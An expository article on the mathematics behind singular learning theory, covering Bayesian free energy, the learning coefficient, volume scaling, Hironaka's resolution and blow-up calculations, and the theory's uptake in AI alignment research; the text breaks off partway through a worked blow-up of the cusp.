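# The mathematics needed for singular learning theory: algebraic geometry, Bayesian statistics and what is lost without them

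## What is singular learning theory, and why does it look hard to enter?

Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of Bayesian statistics for models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has been developing it since the late 1990s. Neural networks are such models, as are many older statistical models with hidden variables. In textbook statistics, the number of parameters, d, determines how heavily Bayesian inference penalises a model for its complexity and how quickly its predictions improve with data. Watanabe proved that in these models the learning coefficient, λ, determines both instead, and it is usually smaller than the textbook value of d/2. Since 2023, some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, have been estimating λ in trained networks to study how structure forms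 inside them.

The theory looks hard to enter because λ comes from algebraic geometry and the proofs use several other subjects. The problem that motivated this mathematics is much easier to understand. A reader with calculus and basic probability can follow it up to the point where the ordinary argument fails.

### The Bayesian set-up

Suppose that X₁, …, Xₙ are independent observations from an unknown distribution q(x), the true distribution. A model is a family of distributions p(x|w), one for each setting w of d real parameters. The prior φ(w) is a probability density over those parameters, which the statistician fixes before seeing any data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability that w gives to the data, then rescales so that the total is one. The result is the posterior:

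p(w | X₁, …, Xₙ) = φ(w) p(X₁|w) ⋯ p(Xₙ|w) / Zₙ, where Zₙ = ∫ φ(w) p(X₁|w) ⋯ p(Xₙ|w) dw.

Most of the theory is about the denominator, Zₙ, which is the probability that the model, averaged over its prior, assigns to the data. The free energy is Fₙ = −log Zₙ. A low free energy means that the model predicted the data well, and a Bayesian comparing two models prefers the one with the lower value. Watanabe (2022) notes in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* that the expected loss on the next observation equals the expected rise in free energy from n observations to n + 1. The way Fₙ grows with n therefore shows how fast the model learns.

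Coin tossing gives a simple example of this growth. Let the single parameter w be the probability of heads, with a uniform prior, and suppose that 100 tosses give 50 heads. The integral can be computed exactly, and the free energy is 71.40. If the coin were known in advance to be fair, the free energy would be 100 log 2 = 69.31. The difference of 2.08 comes from not knowing the bias. With 10,000 tosses, half of them heads, the difference is 4.38. Multiplying the number of tosses by 100 therefore increases the difference by 2.30, which is half the natural logarithm of 100.

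Two more definitions are needed to see where that half comes from. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model at w is

K(w) = ∫ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x|w)] dx.

K(w) is never negative and is zero exactly where the model reproduces the truth. The Fisher information matrix I(w) measures how fast the model's distribution changes as w moves. Its entry in row i and column j is the product of the derivatives of log p(x|w) with respect to wᵢ and wⱼ, averaged over data x drawn from the model at w. If the matrix sends a direction to zero, a small step in that direction leaves the distribution unchanged to first order. At a parameter that reproduces the truth, I(w) equals the Hessian of K, the matrix of K's second derivatives.

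A model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher matrix is positive definite everywhere. Any other model is singular. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) uses these definitions but writes "strictly singular". Watanabe's recent reviews apply "regular" and "singular" to the pair of model and true distribution, which can confuse newcomers who read both.

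### Why a parameter normally costs half a log n

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, gives the regular derivation in a few lines. Suppose a single parameter w₀ reproduces the truth. On average the data favour w₀ over another parameter w by a factor of e^(nK(w)), so if one ignores random fluctuations,

Zₙ ≈ e^(−nSₙ) ∫ e^(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw,

where Sₙ is the average of −log q(Xᵢ) over the sample. Near w₀ the function K is a quadratic bowl, K(w) ≈ ½ (w − w₀)ᵀ I(w₀) (w − w₀). The integrand is then a Gaussian bump, negligible except within a distance of about n^(−1/2) from w₀. The Gaussian integral is a standard one and equals φ(w₀) (2π/n)^(d/2) det I(w₀)^(−1/2). Taking minus the logarithm gives

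Fₙ = nSₙ + (d/2) log n + terms that stay bounded as n grows.

Statisticians call this the Laplace approximation. The posterior concentrates in a ball of radius about n^(−1/2). In d dimensions, such a ball has a volume of about n^(−d/2), so the prior placed only about that share of its probability on the parameters that fit the data. Minus the logarithm of this share is (d/2) log n. For the coin, d = 1, so the coefficient of log n is 1/2.

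Replacing nSₙ with the loss at the best-fitting parameter and dropping the bounded terms turns the formula into the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, a standard tool for choosing between models. Murfet and colleagues point out that this derivation fails for neural networks, because the Laplace approximation holds only for regular models and neural networks are not regular. They also describe the argument against deep networks that results from ignoring this. With a million observations, log n is about 13.8, so each parameter adds about 6.9 to the penalty, and a network with ten million parameters has a penalty of 69 million. A statistician who trusted BIC would therefore almost never choose a deep network.

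### Two crossing lines

The trouble already appears with two parameters. Take the regression y = abx plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, with inputs x scaled so that the average of x² is 1. This is a neural network reduced to almost nothing, one weight b feeding into another weight a. Let the true function be zero, so that y is pure noise. For Gaussian noise K is half the mean squared difference between the model's function and the true one, which gives

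K(a, b) = ½ a²b².

K vanishes when a = 0 or b = 0, so the optimal set is the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. The Hessian of K has b² and a² on its diagonal and 2ab off it. At the point (0, 1) it has one positive eigenvalue and one zero eigenvalue, since K stays zero along the axis. At the origin all four entries vanish. The determinant is zero at every optimal point, so the factor det I(w₀)^(−1/2) in the Laplace formula requires dividing by zero.

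The region of parameters that fit well is also no longer a ball. With n = 10,000, K is at most 1/n when |ab| is below about 0.014. When b is 1, a must stay within 0.014 of zero, which is the ordinary n^(−1/2) width. When b is 0.1, a can be as far as 0.14 from zero, and when b is within 0.014 of zero, a can take any value between −1 and 1. The region is a cross with a thick centre, and it covers about 7.4 per cent of the square on which a and b run from −1 to 1. A regular model with K = ½(a² + b²) would leave a small disc covering 0.016 per cent of the same square. Because much more of the prior fits the data, the penalty is only ½ log n, less a log log n correction, instead of the log n expected from the parameter count.

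The model depends only on the product ab, so we could replace a and b with a single parameter c = ab. This works if the true function is y = x, because the optimal set is then the hyperbola ab = 1, a pair of smooth curves along which one parameter is simply redundant. But if the true function is zero, a uniform prior on the square becomes a density for c that grows like log(1/|c|) and is infinite at the true value, c = 0, so the regular theorem still does not apply. The same model therefore has different penalties for different true functions, which cannot happen in a regular model.

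The podcast host Daniel Filan put a version of this objection to the mathematician Daniel Murfet in a 2024 interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Murfet agreed that uniform symmetries would be a boring technicality. One such symmetry is present in every network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's function unchanged. Murfet and colleagues checked that in feedforward ReLU networks the Fisher matrix is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights. Murfet is interested in how the degeneracy varies across parameter space, because different regions hold different kinds of solution, and Bayesian inference has to trade their accuracy against their degeneracy.

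The crossing lines also appear in models other than neural networks. One example is a mixture of a standard normal distribution, with weight 1 − t, and a normal distribution of mean μ and variance 1, with weight t. If the data come from the standard normal, the mixture fits perfectly everywhere on the lines t = 0 and μ = 0. In the *Preface* (2011) to his book on the theory, Watanabe lists neural networks, mixtures, hidden Markov models and Bayesian networks among the singular models.

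### From a 1999 theorem to alignment research

Statisticians met the problem before anyone had a general theory of it. In 1985 John Hartigan published a paper on how likelihood theory fails for normal mixtures, and in 1993 Katsuyuki Hagiwara and colleagues described the trouble with using a standard information criterion to choose the size of a neural network. The *singular learning theory* entry in nLab, a wiki for mathematicians, dates the recognition that networks are singular to papers of 2003 and 2007, which is too late. Watanabe's 1999 conference paper, *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, had already proved that the averaged free energy of singular models, measured from nSₙ, grows as λ log n, minus a log log n term, with λ no larger than d/2. In its worked example, a network of two tanh units with four parameters and a true function of zero, Watanabe obtained a penalty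 of (2/3) log n instead of the 2 log n given by counting parameters.

The full article, Watanabe's *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines*, appeared two years later in *Neural Computation* (2001). His grant report from that period, KAKEN's *2000 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*, states that he originated the approach himself and did not import it from abroad. *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009) and *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* (2018) present the mature theory.

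For a long time few people outside Japan read them. Even Murfet, an algebraic geometer, thought when he first opened the 2009 book that geometry could not possibly be useful for statistics, and he put it away. He recalls that when he came back to it, the community was mostly Watanabe, Watanabe's students and a few collaborators. Murfet, Susan Wei and four co-authors released their paper on deep learning as a preprint in 2020 and published it in a journal in 2022. They had observed that the theory had made little headway among people who study deep learning, and they wrote the paper as an invitation.

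Alignment researchers became interested soon after. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel wrote to Murfet to ask what the theory could say about alignment. Murfet missed the first email and eventually replied that he did not think it was useful, because the abstract Bayesian theory seemed too far from the way engineers train networks. He changed his mind after more reading. Jesse Hoogland, in the winter 2022 cohort of a training programme for alignment researchers, wrote *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an informal introduction that brought the theory to many readers in the field. Lin (2023), in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, announced a two-week meeting that June, with one week of live-streamed tutorials and one of research talks. Developmental interpretability, a programme that uses the theory to study how structure forms during training, took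 shape around the same time.

In *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, a review for physicists, Watanabe (2024) argues that singularities make neural networks harder to check. A parameter in a singular model has no unique role, so nobody can tell from the weights whether a network has learned what its designer intended. He adds that the posterior can jump between regions of parameter space as data accumulate, and that such a jump is hard to tell apart from a fault.

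### What each branch of mathematics is for

Murfet and colleagues write that singular learning theory requires knowledge of Bayesian statistics, empirical processes and algebraic geometry. Complex analysis and statistical physics are also needed. Each subject serves a different purpose, and the example y = abx shows where most of them are used.

The geometry deals with the shape of K. Where the optimal set crosses itself, no quadratic bowl approximates K, so the Gaussian integral can't be used. A theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 supplies a replacement. For any real analytic K, meaning one that equals its own Taylor series near each point, there is a change of variables that turns K locally into a product of powers of the coordinates. The function ½a²b² already has that form, apart from the constant, which makes it a convenient first example. Most models take real work to put in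 that form. Complex analysis then converts the powers into growth rates in n, by finding where the function ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw becomes infinite for complex z.

The derivation above replaced the likelihood with its average, which avoided a separate difficulty with random data. Watanabe's proof divides the random fluctuation of the log-likelihood by the square root of K, and both are zero on the optimal set. In the example, a single observation with input x and noise ε contributes about √2·xε to the ratio when (a, b) approaches an axis from a quadrant where ab is positive, and about −√2·xε from a quadrant where ab is negative, so the ratio has no well-defined value on the axis. Hironaka's change of variables makes the division possible, provided that the variance of the log-likelihood ratio is suitably bounded. The theory of empirical processes, which studies random functions built from averages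 over a sample, then shows that the fluctuation converges to a Gaussian process.

Physics enters because the posterior has the same formula as the equilibrium state of a physical system, with the negative log-likelihood as its energy. The terms "free energy" and "phase transition" come from physics. So does the idea of temperature, which is more useful in practice. Changing the temperature means raising the likelihood to a power β before applying Bayes' rule, which flattens or sharpens the posterior. The usual estimate of λ relies on a flattened posterior.

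| Subject | What it supplies | Which part of the theory needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian statistics | Posterior, free energy, prediction error | Stating the theorems and comparing models |
| Real analytic geometry | Hironaka's change of variables | Computing λ exactly |
| Complex analysis | Poles of ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw | Turning the geometry into growth rates in n |
| Empirical processes | A Gaussian limit for the random part | Proving the theorems for sampled data |
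| Statistical physics | Temperature, phase transitions, sampling by noisy dynamics | Estimating λ and interpreting training runs |

Much of the subject's reputation for difficulty comes from the order in which Watanabe's proofs use these tools. Almost all of the tools come before the statistical results, so a student who starts at the beginning meets resolutions and poles long before a learning curve.

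### People who prove theorems and people who run estimators

Current work comes from two groups that share definitions, but one does much more of the mathematics. Its researchers prove exact values or bounds for λ in particular families of models. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) studies a classical hidden-variable model rather than a neural network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives an upper bound formula for λ near a chosen parameter of a small network. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) seeks guarantees for a finite number of observations, because Watanabe's formulas describe only the limit of large n. These researchers use the geometry routinely, and their conventions can confuse a newcomer. For instance, *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*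 (2026) works with a threshold that is twice the learning coefficient.

The other group measures λ in trained networks. Its members sample parameters near the weights that training reached and calculate λ for that neighbourhood from how much the loss rises. *Patterning* (2026) quotes Watanabe's expansion of the free energy as a known result and uses λ to explain which of several equally accurate solutions a Bayesian posterior would favour. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes the assumption needed to apply the theory to ordinary training, which is that the neighbourhoods a network passes through can be treated as if they were the regions where a posterior could concentrate. No theorem supports this step. Levine calls the link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, a central open question, and Murfet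 said in his interview that the step lacked a rigorous justification. The case for it rests on experiments, which have grown quickly in scale. According to Levine, researchers have used related estimators to pick out tens of thousands of candidate structures inside a language model with a billion parameters.

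## What does the learning coefficient measure?

Newcomers usually meet λ as a rate at which a volume shrinks. Choose a small tolerance ε and collect every parameter whose divergence K(w) from the truth is at most ε. The prior probability of that region is

V(ε) = ∫ φ(w) dw, taken over all w with K(w) ≤ ε,

and as ε goes to zero it behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, the multiplicity m is a whole number from 1 to d, and c is a positive constant. If K never reaches zero, one subtracts its minimum first. A small λ means that the region shrinks slowly, so parameters that fit almost perfectly are common.

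The same exponent appears in the free energy because, as in the regular case, the penalty is roughly −log V(1/n), where V(1/n) is the share of the prior where K is at most 1/n. Taking the logarithm gives a penalty of roughly λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a constant.

### Four volumes

The simplest case is K = w² on the interval from −1 to 1. The condition w² ≤ ε holds on an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. With two parameters and K = w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. In d dimensions the same argument gives λ = d/2, the value for regular models.

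Now take K = a²b² on the square where a and b run from −1 to 1. This is the crossing-lines example without its factor of ½. The condition is |ab| ≤ √ε. In the quarter of the square where both are positive, b can take any value up to 1 as long as a is below √ε, which contributes an area of √ε. For larger a, b can go up to √ε/a, and integrating this from a = √ε to a = 1 contributes √ε · ½ log(1/ε). Adding the two and multiplying by four gives

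V(ε) = 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

So λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The logarithm appears because every tenfold range of a between √ε and 1 adds the same area.

The last example is K = w₁²w₂⁴ on the same square. Here K ≤ ε when |w₁| ≤ √ε/w₂², and the same two-part integral gives an area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. The region is again a cross, but its arms have different widths. Where w₁ is near zero, K behaves like a multiple of w₁² and the arm has a width of order ε^(1/2). Where w₂ is near zero, K behaves like a multiple of w₂⁴ and the arm has a width of order ε^(1/4). This second arm is far wider for small ε, so it determines the exponent.

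| K | λ | m | Share of the prior with K ≤ 10⁻⁴ | Share with K ≤ 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.008% | 0.0000008% |
| a²b² | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% | 0.10% |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 19% | 2.0% |

The functions a²b² and w₁²w₂⁴ are both zero exactly on the two axes, but their learning coefficients differ. So λ depends on how fast K rises away from the optimal parameters, as well as on which parameters are optimal. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a similar pair of loss surfaces in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*.

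### Counting in bits

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) explains the exponent as an amount of information. Each bit of information can halve the volume left to search, so locating the low-loss region inside a larger ball around a minimum takes −log₂ of the fraction of the ball that the region fills. Halving ε divides the region's volume by about 2^λ, so locating it takes about λ more bits. *Patterning* defines λ as this number of additional bits in the limit of small ε.

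For the disc, each halving of the tolerance ε requires exactly one more bit. For a²b², the logarithm slows the approach to the limit of 0.5 bits per halving, so the figure is 0.41 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.45 at 10⁻⁸. Since the relevant tolerance with n observations is about 1/n, doubling the data also requires about λ more bits.

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this reading for sending data. A sender and a receiver share a model and a finite list of its distributions. The sender names a distribution on the list, using shorter names for those that occupy more parameter volume, and then encodes the data with it. The message is longer than one encoded with the true distribution by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a bounded term. The proof assumes that the model contains the true distribution, that the observations take finitely many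 values and that no probability is too close to zero.

They also give a less formal argument about rounding a network's weights. If a grid cell must have no more volume than the low-loss region, each weight needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits. This is only a lower bound, because a cell can have a small enough volume and still extend outside the region. For K = w₁² in the plane, the formula gives a quarter of log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. But rounding w₁ to within √ε takes half of log₂(1/ε) bits, and a grid with equal spacing uses the same number on w₂, which has no effect on K.

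To test the connection, Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters at many training checkpoints. For each checkpoint, they found the coarsest rounding that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. Over a large part of training, the number of rounding levels needed rose linearly with the estimated λ, with an R² of 0.98. The result supports using the estimates to compare how compressible checkpoints are, but it does not test the volume law, because a loss increase of 0.5 is far from the small-ε limit.

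### Why new coordinates do not change λ

Many researchers have suspected that networks generalise better when training ends in a flat part of the loss surface. They often measure flatness by the eigenvalues or determinant of the Hessian. Cullen and colleagues note that such measures depend on how the network is parameterised.

The network y = abx, in which one weight feeds into another, shows the problem. Let the true function be y = x, so that K = ½(ab − 1)². At the optimal point (1, 1), the nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian is 2. Multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 leaves K unchanged and moves this point to (10, 0.1), where the eigenvalue is 100.01. The sharpness differs fifty-fold even though the network computes the same function at both points. The determinant is again zero at both, so it doesn't help. The learning coefficient is 1/2 at both.

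Lau and colleagues prove that this holds for any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. Such a change multiplies small volumes by the absolute value of its Jacobian determinant, which lies between two positive constants near the point. The new V(ε) therefore lies between two fixed multiples of the old one, so the constant c can change but the exponent and the power of the logarithm cannot. The argument works only in the limit as ε goes to zero, because the volume at any single value of ε can change.

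λ can also change if a smooth change of variables doesn't have a smooth inverse. Substituting w = u³ into K = w² gives K = u⁶. With a uniform prior on u, the region where K < ε has length 2ε^(1/6), so λ falls from 1/2 to 1/6. The map is smooth and one-to-one, but its inverse, the cube root, has infinite slope at zero. If the uniform prior on w is instead converted to a prior on u, its density is proportional to u², which is small near zero, and λ returns to 1/2. Hironaka's change of variables also lacks a smooth inverse, so calculations that use it must keep track of the Jacobian.

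### One neighbourhood or the whole space

Watanabe defined λ for the whole parameter space. Lau and colleagues introduced the local learning coefficient, or LLC, by counting only the parameters in a ball around one local minimum w*, small enough that no point in it has a lower loss than w*. They also replaced K with the loss minus its value at w*, so w* need not be the best parameter overall.

Different optimal points can have different local coefficients. For w₁²w₂⁴ the value is 1/2 at the point (0, 1), where K is close to w₁², and 1/4 at (1, 0), where it is close to w₂⁴. In the limit, the region with the smallest exponent contributes the most volume, so the global coefficient is the smallest of the local ones, here 1/4. The value also depends on the size of the ball. Around the point (0, 0.1), a ball of radius 0.2 reaches the horizontal axis and gives 1/4, while a ball of radius 0.05 does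 not reach it and gives 1/2. To connect the LLC with the free energy of a ball, Lau and colleagues assume that no minimiser in the ball is more degenerate than w*.

A crossing point can also have a smaller coefficient than the points around it. Let K be the square of xy(x + y), which is zero on three lines through the origin. At a typical point of a line, K rises quadratically in one direction and λ = 1/2. But K has degree six, so the disc of radius ε^(1/6) around the origin satisfies K ≤ ε. Its area is of order ε^(1/3), and the coefficient at the origin is in fact 1/3. A calculation that avoids the crossing would give only an upper bound on the global value. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* reports the same difficulty in actual networks. An earlier formula for the smooth points of the optimal set gives a bound that is sometimes far from the known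 coefficient, so the paper derives bounds at the singular points.

The local definition fails at a saddle, a point from which the loss falls in some directions. For every ε > 0, x² − y² is below ε on at least half of any small disc around the origin, so the volume does not shrink to zero with ε and has no positive exponent. This matters for training because networks can spend long periods near saddles. Levine lists finding the right replacement as an open problem and suggests measuring the volume of the points whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. For x² − y², that set has an area of order ε log(1/ε), which would give an exponent of 1.

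### What the volume picture leaves out

This picture is good enough for reading papers, but it assumes the volume law, which can fail even for functions with derivatives of every order. One example is K = e^(−1/w²), with K(0) = 0. The region K ≤ ε has length 2/√(log 1/ε), which shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε. This function is not analytic, since its Taylor series at zero is identically zero although the function is not. For analytic functions the law follows from Hironaka's theorem, which one could not guess from a drawing of level sets.

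Analyticity also explains why λ is rational. For an analytic K, λ is a ratio built from the whole-number powers that Hironaka's change of variables produces. Without analyticity, the volume exponent can be irrational. For example, K = |w|^√2 is not analytic and has volume exponent 1/√2, although its graph looks ordinary.

Grulha (2026), in *On the Divisorial Geometry of Volume Asymptotics of Sublevel Sets*, traces these expansions to classical work by Michael Atiyah, Alexander Varchenko and Jun-ichi Igusa. Grulha also warns that the log canonical threshold of complex geometry need not agree with Watanabe's real version. For w₁² + w₂² + w₃², the real coefficient is 3/2 because the function is zero at only one real point, while the complex threshold is 1 because the function is zero on a surface over the complex numbers. A newcomer who looks up a threshold in an algebraic geometry paper can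 therefore easily get the wrong value.

The size of the low-loss region at one tolerance doesn't determine λ. A minimum where K = 10⁸w⁴ has a learning coefficient of 1/4, smaller than the 1/2 of a minimum where K = w². But at ε = 10⁻⁴ the low-loss interval for K = 10⁸w⁴ is ten times shorter, because the large factor makes the loss rise steeply. The two intervals are equally long at ε = 10⁻⁸, and the minimum with the smaller coefficient has more volume only below that tolerance. If the tolerance is 1/n, this takes about 100 million observations. Someone with less data may care more about the volume than about its exponent, and *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes an algorithm for estimating the size of a low-loss region directly.

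When the optimal set is smooth and K rises quadratically in every direction away from it, 2λ is the number of directions that are not flat. Elsewhere, two ways of counting these directions can disagree. The first is the rank of the Hessian, which counts the directions in which K rises quadratically. Half this rank is a lower bound on the local coefficient. The second is d minus the dimension of the optimal set, and half of that is an upper bound. λ can lie strictly between the two bounds, and neither count determines its exact value. For K = w⁴, the rank is 0 but λ is 1/4. For K = w₁²w₂⁴, the second count is 1, which would give λ = 1/2, but λ is 1/4.

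### Complexity for one model

Since a smaller λ means fewer bits, it is easy to conclude that a network with a small λ has learned a simple function. Lau and colleagues built a one-parameter model to show that this does not follow:

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x), with w between 0 and 1.

Here f₁ is a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ is a complicated one, such as a random lookup table. Complexity in this example means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function.

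If f₂, the lookup table, is the truth, the best parameter is w = 0. The model's error is then w⁸ times the difference between the two functions, so K is proportional to w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16. If f₁, the identity function, is the truth, the best parameter is w = 1. Near that point 1 − w⁸ is approximately 8(1 − w), so K is quadratic and λ = 1/2. If we scale the functions so that the constant in front of w¹⁶ is 1 and set ε = 10⁻⁴, about 56 per cent of a uniform prior fits the lookup table to within ε, but only 0.13 per cent fits the identity. With a million observations, the leading penalty is 0.9 for the lookup table and 6.9 for the identity.

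The difference comes entirely from the eighth power. If the parameter were t = w⁸, with a uniform prior on t, both coefficients would be 1/2. Replacing t by w⁸ has the same effect as the cubic substitution above, because the inverse is not smooth at zero. It gives the lookup table far more prior mass.

Lau and colleagues conclude that λ measures how much information a particular model needs to reach a solution. A preference for small λ cannot by itself explain why neural networks tend to learn simple functions, an objection they credit to Joar Skalse. They also think their example is contrived, because the weights of a real network do more than blend two ready-made functions. They compare these weights to source code rather than to tuning constants. They therefore think λ might depend much less on the choice of model among neural networks, but they have no proof.

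## How much algebraic geometry does the definition need?

Watanabe defines λ using the change of variables that Hironaka's theorem supplies. To follow the definition, a reader needs partial derivatives, substitution in a multiple integral and a few geometric terms. The reader can accept the theorem without its proof and work only with the list of exponents it produces.

### Analytic functions and their zeros

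Pepin Lehalleur (2024), in the lecture slides *Singular learning theory*, calls analyticity the theory's key assumption. The density p(x|w) must be analytic in w, and K is then analytic too under mild conditions. Polynomials, exponentials, sines and tanh are all real analytic.

The assumption that K is analytic restricts how it can vanish. A smooth function can have any closed set as its zero set, but an analytic function of one variable has only isolated zeros unless it is zero everywhere. Near each isolated zero, it behaves like a whole-number power of the distance to that zero. With more variables, the zero set can contain curves and surfaces that cross or come to a point, and describing these requires geometry.

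A singular point of a curve f = 0 is a point on the curve where every first derivative of f is zero. For f = y² − x³, the derivatives are −3x² and 2y, so the only singular point is the origin, where the curve has a sharp point called a cusp. Near any other point of the curve, f can serve as a coordinate w, so f² becomes w² and the local learning coefficient is 1/2.

The same test gives no information when applied to K. Since K is never negative, every optimal parameter is a minimum, and all the first derivatives vanish there. Pepin Lehalleur's slides therefore call every optimal parameter a singularity of K, even in a regular model. This is a different use of the term from Watanabe's "singular model".

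*Measuring Singularities with Frobenius* (Benito, Faber and Smith, 2013) shows that the lowest degree among the terms of f is too crude a measure of how bad a singular point is. That degree is two for xy, the cusp y² − x³ and y² − x¹⁷, but their singularities get worse in that order, and the learning coefficient distinguishes all three.

### The formula

Suppose first that K = u^(2k) on the interval from −1 to 1, with a prior density proportional to |u|^h. Then K ≤ ε when |u| ≤ ε^(1/(2k)), and integrating |u|^h over these values of u gives a multiple of ε^((h+1)/(2k)).

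If K is a product of powers of several coordinates, each coordinate has its own ratio. The smallest ratio determines the exponent, and each further coordinate that ties for smallest adds a factor of log(1/ε). For w₁²w₂⁴ with a uniform prior, the ratios are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4. For a²b², both ratios are 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. These values agree with the areas found by direct integration.

Such a product is in normal crossing form. Its zero set is a union of coordinate hyperplanes, such as the two axes of the plane. Three lines through one point of the plane do not have this form, because only two of them can be axes.

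Hironaka's change of variables always produces this form. The new variables live on a manifold, a space that ordinary coordinates describe near each point but perhaps not all at once. A chart is one such coordinate system, in the way that one page of an atlas covers part of the globe. For an analytic K on a closed and bounded parameter set, Watanabe states the theorem as follows. There is an analytic map w = g(u) from a manifold to the parameter set such that in each of finitely many charts

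K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d),

φ(g(u)) |g′(u)| = b(u) |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|.

Here |g′(u)| is the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant, the factor by which g stretches small volumes, and b(u) is a positive function. Away from the optimal set g is one-to-one, so the change of variables counts no volume twice. The real log canonical threshold, which is the geometers' name for λ, is

λ = min (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), over all charts and all coordinates j.

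A coordinate with k_j = 0 has an infinite ratio, so it doesn't affect the minimum. The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates in a single chart that attain the minimum.

The exponents h_j depend on the prior as well as the Jacobian. A prior that is positive on the optimal set adds nothing to them, but one that vanishes there can increase them. Watanabe's example is the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix and is therefore zero wherever that matrix is degenerate. With this prior, λ is at least d/2 even in a singular model, so the usual reduction in the penalty disappears.

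### Blowing up a point

Hironaka's construction is a sequence of steps called blow-ups. Blowing up the origin of the plane replaces that point with the set of all lines through it, so curves that pass through the origin in different directions no longer meet there. *Distribution of Flux Vacua around Singular Points in Calabi-Yau Moduli Space*, a string theory paper, notes in an appendix that in one chart the blow-up is the change of coordinates from (x, y) to (x, y/x).

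One chart uses u = x and the slope v = y/x as coordinates, so x = u and y = uv. A vertical line has no slope, so a second chart, with x = uv and y = v, covers the vertical direction and those near it.

Take K = x² + y² with a uniform prior. In the chart x = u, y = uv,

K = u² + u²v² = u²(1 + v²).

The derivatives of x with respect to u and v are 1 and 0, and those of y are v and u, so the Jacobian determinant is 1·u − 0·v = u. The factor 1 + v² stays between 1 and 2 for slopes v between −1 and 1, so it doesn't affect the exponents. Since u has power 2 in K and power 1 in the Jacobian, it gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The coordinate v has power 0 in K, so it doesn't contribute. By symmetry the other chart gives the same answer, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

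Computing the area confirms this. For a fixed slope v, K ≤ ε means |u| ≤ √(ε/(1 + v²)), and integrating the Jacobian |u| over that range gives ε/(1 + v²). Integrating over all slopes gives πε, the area of the disc.

A single blow-up also explains the value 1/3 for three lines through the origin. For K = x²y²(x + y)², the same substitution gives u⁶v²(1 + v)², again with Jacobian u. The ratio for u is 2/6 = 1/3, and each of the three lines has ratio 1/2. Only u attains the minimum, so the multiplicity is m = 1. Pepin Lehalleur's slides mistakenly give a multiplicity of 3 for this function.

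A blow-up can replace a larger set than a point, such as a line. An appendix to *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* works through (x² + y²)z² with the substitution x = u, y = uv and z unchanged. This substitution replaces the whole z-axis, although the appendix describes it as replacing the origin. The function becomes u²z²(1 + v²) with Jacobian u, so the ratios are 1 for u and 1/2 for z, and λ = 1/2.

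Watanabe lists a rule that gives this answer without a blow-up. When K is a product of functions of separate variables and the prior factorises in the same way, λ is the smallest of the functions' coefficients. If K is instead a sum of such functions, λ is the sum of their coefficients.

### The cusp

Now let K = (y² − x³)², which is zero exactly on the cusp curve. It is easier to work with f = y² − x³ and square the result. Three blow-ups are necessary, each at the only point that still needs one.

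**First blow-up.** Setting x = u and y = uv gives

f = u²v² − u³ = u²(v² − u), with Jacobian u.

The cusp has become the smooth parabola u = v², but the parabola is tangent to the line u = 0 at the origin, so f is not yet a product of powers of coordinates there. *Explicit Construction of Complete Kahler Metrics of Saper Type by Desingularization*, which uses the cusp as its worked example, continues past this stage for the same reason. In the other chart, f = v²(1 − u³v), which needs no more work because the factor in brackets is close to 1 near v = 0.

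Grulha and Prokopczyk (2026), in *Geometric Criteria for Morrey Admissibility via the Real Log-Canonical Threshold*, distinguish ordinary resolutions from log resolutions. An ordinary resolution makes the zero set smooth, which shows where K vanishes but not how quickly. λ requires a log resolution, which also turns both the function and the Jacobian into products of powers, and these powers are needed to find the rate.

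**Second blow-up.** At the point u = v = 0, set u = st and v = t. This substitution has Jacobian t, and the earlier Jacobian u becomes st, so

f = s²t³(t − s), with total Jacobian st².

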